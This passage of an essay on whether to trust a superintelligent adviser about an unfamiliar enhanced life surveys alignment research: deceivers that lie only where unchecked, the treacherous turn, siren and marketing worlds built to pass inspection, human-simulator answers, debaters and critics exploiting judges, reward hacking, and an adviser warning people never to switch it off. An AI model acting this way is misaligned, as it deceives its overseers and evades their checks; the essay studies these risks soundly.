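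If Ana had started with 5% for "reliable everywhere" and 20% for "reliable only where checked", the same record would have raised them to 20% and 80%. So a long record is strong evidence that the adviser isn't guessing, but how far she should trust the adviser about the enhancement depends on the odds she gave these two possibilities before seeing the record.

Those odds needn't be arbitrary. People generalise beyond what they have checked all the time, and a general skill is often the simplest explanation of many successes. According to Alexander, general-purpose AI models also seem to be only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, which suggests that forecasting draws on broad abilities. But developers can most easily train a system on answers they know how to grade, which is a reason to expect it to be better at those. AI systems had trouble with conditional questions, and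 superforecasters had trouble with AI progress, so skill at some questions doesn't always carry over to others. Ana would be rash to assume that it carries over to questions about forty minds sharing their memories.

An adviser can also be "reliable only where checked" for two very different reasons. It may do its best on every question but lack the knowledge to answer some of them, or it may know the answers and lie when nobody can catch it. A test that exposes a lack of knowledge may fail to expose this kind of dishonesty.

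### Telling the two apart

People can find some errors in a forecast without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the adviser gives a 40% chance that Ana will be content and still playing the piano in thirty years, but elsewhere gives a 30% chance that she will still be playing then. At least one figure is wrong, because she can't be more likely to be both content and playing than to be playing. She could also put the same question in different words to several copies of the adviser that can't see one another's answers, and check whether the answers agree.

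The computer scientists Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to a superhuman chess engine in 2023. Nobody knew the correct evaluation of a difficult position, but a position and its mirror image, with the colours swapped, must have the same evaluation. The engine sometimes evaluated them quite differently, so people who could not beat it could still show that it had made a mistake.

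Consistency tests are better for identifying a bad forecaster than for confirming a good one. An adviser that overrated every enhancement in the same way could still give perfectly consistent answers. A dishonest superintelligence would presumably take care not to contradict itself.

Hidden checks would make it harder for a dishonest adviser to lie undetected. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and lies on 20 of them, and people secretly check 50 answers chosen at random. The chance that they catch at least one lie is about 64%. If it lies only once, the chance falls to 5%. If it can tell which questions people are able to check, it can lie only on the others, and the checks will catch nothing. The best hidden checks would therefore use questions that seem impossible to check but can be checked. A replayable world like Freeciv can supply some, as long as the adviser believes the questions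 are real.

Knowing how the adviser works could help in a way that more successes can't. Someone who has only compared a thermometer's readings with the weather has little reason to trust it at untested temperatures, but someone who knows how mercury expands can work out over what range it will be accurate. If researchers could trace the adviser's forecast about the forty minds to the same knowledge and methods that produced its correct forecasts about hips, that would favour "reliable everywhere". Such an explanation might itself be too complicated for people to follow, a problem that debates between AI systems and machine-checked proofs are meant to get around.

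It also matters whether the adviser admits ignorance. Testers can measure this by asking factual questions and counting how often a system gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. Suppose a bold adviser and a cautious one each fail to answer 100 questions correctly. The bold one answers 60 of them wrongly and the cautious one only 5, and both admit ignorance on the rest.

The cautious adviser would be more useful to Ana, since she could take its willingness to answer as a sign that it had some basis for the answer. If it said "I don't know" about velling, she would at least learn where its knowledge ended. But testers can count wrong guesses only on questions whose answers they already have, so a system could learn to be modest about obscure facts and remain overconfident about enhanced lives. An adviser trying to get Ana to accept could also admit ignorance about many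 small matters so that she would believe what it said about the important one.

### Using the adviser to vouch for itself

Ana might ask the adviser to report on its own reliability, but she would already have to trust the adviser to rely on its report. The philosopher William Alston described a more general version of this problem in 1986. To show that sense perception is reliable, you would collect many cases in which it gave the right result, but you would have to look or listen to check each result. Alston called this epistemic circularity. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, as it is in an ordinary circular argument, but nobody can use the argument without already relying on perception. He thought the argument could still justify its conclusion if perception was in fact reliable. He also recognised that a believer in crystal balls could construct the same kind of argument by consulting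 the ball.

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne never checks whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes both that the tank is full and that the reading is correct. After weeks of this, she declares that the gauge has a perfect record. Her reasoning is clearly flawed even if the gauge works, because she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken one.

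Ana would repeat Roxanne's mistake if she had only the adviser's word that its earlier clients were happy. For the hip replacement, she can avoid it by visiting her neighbour. Avoiding it will become harder as machines take over the checking as well as the forecasting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically writes forecasting questions and later determines the answers. Automation is sensible here because testing forecasters takes so many questions. But if the forecaster and the automated judge shared a mistaken idea of what makes a client satisfied, their agreement would add to the forecaster's track record without being evidence that clients were satisfied.

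A defender of the adviser can reply that Alston's problem applies to everyone. Ana can't check her memory without remembering something, or her eyesight without using her senses, and it would be absurd for her to stop trusting them. The defender may conclude that if circularity doesn't discredit memory and eyesight, it shouldn't discredit the adviser.

The reply shows that Ana can't reasonably demand a guarantee free of circularity. But her senses have passed tests that they could have failed. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and such conflicts have taught her when not to trust her eyes. Her diary sometimes contradicts her memory. Roxanne's procedure could never have produced a conflict, and neither could asking the adviser whether it is right about the forty minds. Ana also has to rely on her senses in general, because without them she would have nothing left to reason with,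 but she can do without the adviser's opinion on this one question by staying as she is.

### When every observation fits

Independent checks are of little use if people can explain away any result. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares arguments about superintelligence with a debate about God. According to one well-known argument, a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering seems to serve no such good, so it probably doesn't, and God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "doesn't" because they think people know too little about possible goods, and God may have reasons beyond our grasp.

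Critics of Bostrom proposed testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answered with what he called the treacherous turn, in which a hostile AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. He holds that apparent kindness therefore doesn't show that a machine is safe. Danaher likened this reasoning to that of sceptical theists, who hold that apparent evil doesn't show that God is bad or absent.

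Ana could face both arguments at once. If the first volunteer weeps for a year after the enhancement, a believer in the adviser can say that its reasons lie beyond human understanding. If a hundred volunteers flourish, a sceptic can say that the adviser is waiting for a chance to do harm. Critics of sceptical theism, Danaher notes, add that a God with reasons beyond our grasp might also have such reasons for lying to us. Likewise, an adviser that cared only about Ana's good might deceive her for a purpose she couldn't understand, so she couldn't conclude that it was honest even if she had proof that it was kind.

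Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may be an absurd idea, because it resembles David Hume's doubt that past sunrises give us any reason to expect another, which everyone ignores in practice. He thinks it could also be correct, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom was and consider halting AI research altogether. In the paper, Danaher suggested that an existing system such as IBM's Watson might already be hiding its abilities. The researcher Kaj Sotala objected that we know enough about how such systems work to rule this out, as Danaher reports in a later summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Danaher conceded the point about existing systems, but he still doubts that anyone would recognise when a more advanced one began to deceive.

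The comparison with Hume seems incomplete, because the sun has no motive to deceive and an AI might. An observation can also be compatible with two explanations and still favour one of them. Suppose an honest adviser would pass every test, while a treacherous one would slip up on 1% of them. The chance that the treacherous adviser passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. If it slips up only once in 10,000 tests, its chance of passing all 300 is 97%, and a clean record is almost no evidence of honesty. Testing therefore works well on clumsy deceivers but becomes less useful as the system becomes more capable. A failed test would still be very informative, provided Ana doesn't let anyone explain it away. She could partly guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would make her decline.

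### Limits that apply to any forecaster

Even a perfectly honest superintelligence couldn't predict some things. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place. If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. No measurement can be perfect, so greater intelligence can't remove this limit.

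Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, though they say the question is partly unsolved. This wouldn't make the adviser's forecast worthless. People can predict that July will probably be warmer than January thirty years from now, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given day. Likewise, the adviser might know that Ana will be content on most afternoons even if it can't predict what she will do on a particular one. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages themselves shift unpredictably, and nobody knows whether a mind joined to thirty-nine others would be such a system.

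One reader of the essay replied that intelligent agents often steer instead of predicting. An expert pinball player can't foresee the ball's whole path, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Similarly, an adviser that redesigned Ana's mind and stayed in charge of it could correct her mood whenever it began to fall, and so could forecast forty years of contentment with great confidence. Its forecast would be accurate because it controlled her, and we couldn't tell from a good score whether an adviser had used control or foresight. Harford quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you make them be there.

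Hearing a forecast can also change the outcome. If the adviser tells Ana that she will give up the piano within a year, she may practise every day to prove it wrong. A forecast can also help make itself true. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of being content with the enhanced life if the adviser tells her "90%", because she goes in hopeful and her sister supports her, but only a 30% chance if it tells her "30%", because she goes in frightened and her sister stays away. Either forecast would be honest, and over many clients like Ana, either would be perfectly calibrated. The adviser has to choose which one to make true, and its track record can't show how it will choose.

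The more confident forecast would have the better expected Brier score in this case, 0.09 against 0.21, and it also happens to be the better one for Ana. But a forecast of "5%" would score better still, with an expected score under 0.05, if hearing it reduced her chance to 5%. In that case, an adviser that cared only about its record would choose the forecast that frightens her.

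## Approving a future after inspecting a prediction of it

Ana can't learn much from a track record about a kind of life that nobody has led, so she might ask to see the life for herself. The adviser would produce a detailed prediction of her next forty years, she could look at any part of it, and the enhancement would go ahead only if she approved. Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" would similarly look at a predicted outcome and could veto it. Ana would still have to trust the prediction, but she would no longer have to take the adviser's word that the life was good.

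In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this could go terribly wrong even if the prediction were perfect.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong imagined a secretly evil superintelligence whose builders have confined it to designing possible futures and showing them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. They have also made it carry out every step honestly, so it can choose only which futures to present. Armstrong thought it would still do harm by designing a siren world, which people find irresistible when they inspect it but which hides something terrible.

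He described how he might fall for one himself. The world looks complicated and rather frightening at first, but he feels drawn to look further. The longer he looks, the more he seems to learn about what makes a life worthwhile, including things he had only half grasped before. Whenever he has a doubt, he looks more closely and it goes away. Meanwhile people are suffering in details too fine for any human mind to examine. Ana would find this hard to guard against, because being seduced by such a world would feel like coming to understand it.

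The evil superintelligence makes the danger vivid, but the argument works without it:

1. People inspect a future using their values, the questions they think to ask, the summaries they rely on and whatever tricks they have for catching a cheat. All of this is far simpler than the future itself.
2. Some possible futures would therefore pass the inspection brilliantly and still be terrible in ways it misses.
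3. A search that ranks futures by how well they pass rewards passing, whatever else is true of them.
4. If the search covers enough futures, it will find some that exploit weaknesses in the inspection, and it will rank them above futures that are merely good.

Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. If people use a summary score, then an automated test, then a brief look, the search will favour futures that score well, pass the test and appeal to whoever looks.

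A future can also rank highest without hiding anything terrible. Armstrong called a future optimised for seeming good a "marketing world". He imagined two superintelligences, one with a population of happy people whom it leaves largely alone and the other with puppets that look exactly like people. He asked which would score higher on a scale that outside observers use to rank worlds. The second would, because even really happy people sometimes frown, for example over a crossword, while the puppets can smile for sixteen hours a day. The adviser could truthfully report this smiling to the observers.

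### How long to search

Siren worlds are probably rare, because a world that conceals suffering needs both the suffering and a means of concealing it, while a good world needs neither. But their rarity protects people only if the search is short.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a fraud that looks better than any honest candidate, one in ten is actually good, and the rest are visibly bad. A search of *n* candidates includes at least one fraud with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Anyone who picks the best-looking candidate will pick a fraud if there is one.

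| Candidates searched | Picks a fraud | Picks a good future | Finds nothing acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.5% | 34.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Searching more widely helps at first, because a search of ten often finds nothing worth having. After that it makes things worse.

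One of Armstrong's remedies is to choose at random among the futures that seem good enough, rather than search for the best one. Good futures outnumber frauds, so people will usually get a good one. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable future the search finds, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own way of limiting the search. With the figures above, there are a hundred good candidates for every fraud, so the first acceptable one is a fraud about 1% of the time.

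Armstrong also suggested restricting the search to futures that depend on a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. If one in 1,000 were a fraud, there would still be tens of thousands of frauds, but Armstrong expected them to be far rarer. In one of his examples, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10¹⁰² worlds would then find about a hundred acceptable worlds and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds. He added that the method fails if any of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimises for passing the inspection.

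The real proportions are unknown, so nobody knows when to stop. Ana also can't see how many futures the adviser considered before showing her one. If it tried a million designs and kept the one that scored highest on a model of her, she would be accepting the winner of a very long search even if she took the first future she saw. She would need to know how the adviser chose the enhancement, as well as what it would do.

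Another commenter asked why the best-looking future should be worse than a random acceptable one. The future that most impresses people is probably not the best possible one, but it could still be better than average. If looks and real quality were unrelated among the acceptable futures, choosing by looks would do no harm, because it would amount to choosing at random.

A simple model supports this objection. Suppose the real quality of futures follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Ana's errors in judging them follow a bell curve with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. On average, the best-looking of ten futures would look like a 72 but really be a 61, and the best-looking of a thousand would look like a 96 but really be a 73. Ana would be disappointed both times, but the longer search would still get her a better life. Long searches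 become dangerous when a few of her errors are enormous, as they are with the frauds in the table.

One commenter gave a reason to expect enormous errors. As a future gets closer to perfect, it becomes harder to improve, but a human inspector stays about as easy to fool. Beyond some point, a search would therefore find new ways to fool the inspector more easily than it would find real improvements. The same commenter pointed out that the best-looking future might still be very good. That seems right. Ana's approval would be weak evidence about a future selected by a long search, but that wouldn't mean the future was a disaster.

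### How true statements can mislead

Armstrong's confined system can mislead without lying, and the adviser could do the same to Ana by choosing which days to show her. Even if a fifth of the roughly 14,600 days in the forty years would be miserable, the adviser could show her a hundred happy ones, all predicted accurately. Ana can prevent this by choosing the hundred days at random, since about twenty of them would then be miserable.

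But a random choice of days, like the hidden checks on the adviser's answers, can easily miss something rare. If one day in 1,000 would be agony, her hundred days would probably include none of the fifteen or so bad ones. She could ask to see the worst day, but she would have to define "worst" for the adviser, and a siren world would be bad in ways her definition left out.

Checks on accuracy also leave room for influence. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a system can reach the correct verdict and still choose which correct claims to present, in what order and how to frame them. In their mathematical model, a system reports a long series of probabilities to a checker that tolerates small errors in each one. The system can adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey information about a question nobody asked it to settle. Each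 report reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of reports.

For example, if Ana's checks can detect only errors of three percentage points or more, the adviser could overstate the probability of every pleasant outcome by two points. No single forecast would fail her checks, but two hundred of them together would make the future look better than the adviser actually predicts. Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of reports for errors that consistently go in the same direction. This would leave less room for such distortion but give the checker more work. It wouldn't help if the adviser misled Ana by selecting which accurate statements to give her.

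### Getting a system to say what it knows

Ana could question the adviser about the prediction. If the adviser always told her what it knew, she could ask whether the smiling people were puppets. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI controls its machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. For each plan, the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. One plan stops a thief. Another lets the thief take the diamond but tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The two videos could look identical. But the AI has to account for the tampering to predict the second video correctly, so in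 some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to get it to report this. Installing more cameras helps only until the AI finds plans that fool all of them.

Training the AI on questions that people can answer confidently does not ensure that it will answer harder ones truthfully, because two very different systems would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the AI's information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever the person would be right. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

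Suppose the predicted film shows the enhanced Ana laughing with the other minds, and Ana asks whether that woman is happy. A direct translator would answer from what the adviser knows about the woman's state of mind. A human simulator would predict that Ana, having seen the laughter, expects a yes, and would say yes. Ana would take this as confirmation of her impression, although the simulator had only repeated that impression back to her.

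*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that training can't guarantee honesty if it rewards a system's behaviour and has no preference among equally capable systems. The paper counts an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, such training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator.

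The first result doesn't rule out that training could still produce an honest system by chance. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so their theorem doesn't cover questions about velling.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside a system, and some of these have worked fairly well. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives a language model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal activity to identify which one it represents as correct. Across eight models, accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The signal stayed strong when a model withheld an answer it had learned, and fell when that knowledge had been erased.

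*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models trained by their developers to censor political topics. The models sometimes answered correctly anyway, so they evidently had the knowledge. Several methods made them more truthful, but none eliminated false answers. According to *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report on the problem, is now trying to explain step by step how neural networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations to detect misalignment.

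Dingeto's test could help Ana find out whether the adviser expects her to keep visiting her sister, because she can write down the possible answers. She couldn't do that for a question she lacks the concepts to ask.

### Handing the question to a later self

Judging the distant future may require ideas that people don't yet have, so Christiano and colleagues didn't expect their approach to answer directly how good the consequences are. They suggested that a person should judge only what happens to her over the next day or so, and use that to choose which possible version of herself to trust with the next decision. For example, Ana might prefer a version of herself tomorrow who has eaten and slept to one who hasn't. The version she chose would then choose a successor, and after many steps someone much wiser would judge the distant future.

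Small errors could accumulate along the chain, just as Ana could drift from her original concerns through fifty enhancements that each seemed minor. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it in ordinary life, where the choices they make now shape who will make later ones.

They were more worried about manipulation that nobody notices. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and five years later decides to devote her time to making paperclips. She can find nothing wrong with how she reached that decision. They tentatively suggest comparing her with versions of herself who watched other advertisements that she would have been just as willing to watch. If nearly all of them think the paperclip plan is bad, she should distrust the version who likes it.

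Ana could ask for a similar comparison. Suppose the adviser could have introduced the enhancement in a hundred ways that she would consider equally fair, and she would have accepted after only three of them. If it used one of those three, she should suspect that she accepted more because of the presentation than because of the enhancement itself. But to make this comparison, she would need an honest prediction of how she would have responded to the other ninety-seven.

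### Why a proof is easier to trust than a life

People can reasonably trust some results without following the reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are almost the same, except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows fairly slowly with the size of the table. The proofs show that for the permanent it grows faster than any polynomial. Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

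Someone who can't follow either proof still has two good reasons to trust the result. Mathematicians understand the statement, so they can confirm that the definitions given to Lean are the intended ones. The checker is also simple compared with the proof. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules that people can examine. Unless the checker has a bug, even a far more intelligent author couldn't get an invalid step past it.

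"This life is good" fails the first condition because people don't agree on what it means, and each of the five standards Ana considered would give it a different meaning. If velling is part of what makes the life good, she couldn't even read the full definition. The statement also fails the second condition, because a program can't check a claim that nobody has stated exactly. That leaves only Ana's own judgement, which is complicated and could be fooled by a clever enough author.

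The adviser could choose an exact definition, such as Ana rating at least 90% of her days above 8 out of 10. It might then prove that this result follows from a model of her brain and the procedure. Lean could confirm the deduction, but not whether the model matched her brain or whether those ratings were what she should care about.

Some methods, of which debate is the best known, are designed to keep part of the advantage of proof for questions that need human judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes protocols in which an efficient algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim.

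### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and together they can narrow a huge disagreement to a small one. If one system says that Ana will stay close to her sister and the other denies it, they may turn out to disagree only about whether the procedure damages a particular group of memories. Ana could ask for evidence on that point without following the rest of the argument. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

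Recent experiments suggest that debate helps people with factual questions, at least compared with a single adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems. With a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of them kept their answer. Ana also has one adviser, though hers may be right far more than half the time.

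Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger improvement from a lower starting point. In experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, they arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is only a little better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

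Ana might prefer to let a familiar, less powerful AI judge on her behalf, but results for AI judges were mixed. When researchers gave the models no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without criticism from a second debater. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings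 are too few to establish a rule, but it seems reasonable that an objection would also help Ana only if she can check it.

Debate can also make training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. This resembles searching for futures that pass inspection. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%.

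The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that a limit can stop a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used extra jargon, wordiness, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. With the same evidence, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might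 have less effect. A superintelligent debater could presumably select its arguments in the same way, with a much better model of its judge.

### Has anyone tested debate on a question of value?

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need those to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks that debate training might help with, but they tested only mathematics. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply where no program can check the answer.

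In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions before an AI judge. The questions had no agreed answers, so they couldn't measure how often the judge was right. When a model could choose its side and read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, it tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they had believed beforehand, which is mildly encouraging for debate. But when another AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debaters' own beliefs as better.

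No judge in these studies had to predict what an experience would be like for someone. Researchers could test this with a small experience, such as a five-minute date. Two AI systems would argue about how much a woman will enjoy the date, a judge would choose between their predictions, and the woman would rate the date afterwards. That would show whether debate improves predictions of people's feelings, but not whether a judge can recognise a good life.

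A second superintelligence with a reason to oppose the first could be very useful to Ana in evaluating the offer. If the first had hidden fifteen days of agony among 14,600, the second could tell her which days to look at. It would help less with a marketing world, which may have nothing hidden. And if both systems agreed on every fact about velling and disagreed only about whether a life full of it was worth having, narrowing the debate would bring Ana back to the question she had been unable to answer.

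## Whether people should keep a veto over a future they do not understand

If Ana still can't judge a life full of velling after the inspection and debate, she can say no. In his 2004 essay on what a superintelligence should do for people, Yudkowsky considered, among other questions, whether an AI should always respect that answer.

### Fred and the two boxes

In the essay, Yudkowsky describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in box B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. In the deeper sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. The idea resembles ideal adviser theories, but Yudkowsky meant it as a goal for a machine.

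It seems natural to say that Fred wants box B because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would be almost the same man. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what his people believe. Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person whose wish it is:

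- At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained.
- At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, and would then find the wish obvious.
- At long distance, they would find it blankly incomprehensible.

A wish to stop Ana's migraines with a new treatment is at short distance. A wish to share memories with thirty-nine other people might be at medium distance, if months of lessons could persuade her. A wish to spend her days velling is at long distance. A wish that outrages Ana is not at long distance, because she has to understand something about it to be outraged.

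Yudkowsky thought a person helping a friend should act on a guess about the friend's wishes only if the friend would readily agree once it was explained. People are bad at working out what others would want, and too willing to interfere for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought a machine would need different precautions.

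He offered all this as provisional. He called his measures ad hoc, said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005, and added a note that part of the essay had become obsolete within two days. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, advises against trying it with the first advanced AI.

### Warnings and instructions

Yudkowsky wanted distance to weaken "do this" much faster than it weakens "don't do that". In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one can now understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

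The probability is 80% either way, so something else has to justify the difference. Yudkowsky argues that ruling out a few futures takes less control over people than steering them into a particular one. Protecting the cheesecakes also leaves people free to eat them later, if they come to see the point. Cheesecake is easy to bake again, but the same reasoning applies to things nobody could replace, such as Ana's love for her sister.

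The rule works less well when refusing causes the harm. Suppose Ana has an infection that will certainly kill her within a month, and the adviser recommends a drug that has an 80% chance of curing her and a 20% chance of killing her immediately. She can't follow how the drug works. She should still take it, even though "take this drug" is an instruction, because she understands the goal of staying alive. If she declined, she would also lose the chance to make any later decisions.

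The adviser could also rephrase its instruction as a warning, such as "don't let the infection run its course", so a rule that depended on the wording would be useless. Yudkowsky's version depends on how narrow a range of futures someone is aiming for or avoiding, but if only one drug works, avoiding death means taking that drug. It seems better to ask which choice leaves Ana more able to change her mind. That question usually favours declining an irreversible enhancement and accepting a cure. It would not help her if the enhancement were the only cure, because she could lose her life by declining it and most of what she cares about by accepting it.

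Heeding a warning can also do harm. Suppose the adviser mistakenly warned against a vaccine that would save a thousand lives a year, for reasons nobody could follow. If people obeyed for ten years, ten thousand people would die who could have been saved. A dishonest adviser could also warn people never to switch it off or consult a rival. In Yudkowsky's scheme the warnings come from people's own extrapolated wishes, but Ana has only the adviser's word for what those are. She has good reason to give its warnings less weight when they would stop people from checking or replacing it.

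### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if the extrapolation worked as designed and still harmed people. The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before making it irrevocable, or appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded to look instead. This person, the Last Judge, could only approve the outcome or stop it. He left open whether a safe design would need such a judge.

He worried that a judge would let people of the past veto a better future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He considered it guaranteed that something about the distant future would horrify people today, because things will get better. A judge who vetoed whatever horrified her would therefore reject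 every greatly improved future, along with many bad ones.

His example depends on which American is judging. A woman enslaved in Virginia in 1800 might have found much of the year 2000 shocking, but she would hardly have voted to keep slavery. So it would help a judge to ask whom a shocking change harms and whom it frees, provided the prediction doesn't misrepresent them. *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that language models have given people a sudden look at the distant future, which naturally scares most of them. Their fear isn't good evidence about whether that future would be better or worse, since an unfamiliar future could frighten them either way.

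A judge who is easily shocked can still be worth having if the bad futures she vetoes are bad enough. Suppose that 80 of 100 predicted futures would be good and 20 bad, and that she vetoes 40 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones. A veto keeps the present, which is worth 50, while a good future is worth 100 and a bad one 0. The average result is 80 without her and 69 with her, so she does more harm than good. If a bad future is worth −500 instead, the average is −20 without her and 59 with her.

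Yudkowsky would let the judge approve or veto the outcome but not change it, because he thought nobody should steer humanity's future to suit themselves. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a machine to extrapolate their wishes. If they look at the result, they may be so horrified by its lack of glorious deaths in battle that they override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming mistake may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one volunteer look, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if she says no, so that the programmers learn nothing except her answer.

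Ana doesn't need that restriction for a decision about her own life. She can reject one design, say what she disliked and ask for another. But she should become more suspicious with each rejection. Arbital notes that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky thought programmers should have perhaps three attempts. Suppose a sound design process produces good enhancements 90% of the time, ones with hidden flaws 5% of the time and ones with visible flaws 5% of the time. For a poor process, the figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. Ana thinks the adviser is equally likely to be using either. If the first design passes her inspection, the chance that it is good is about 83%. If she rejects three designs and the fourth passes, the chance that it is good is only about 25%, because the process is almost certainly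 the poor one.

### When the judge says yes to the wrong thing

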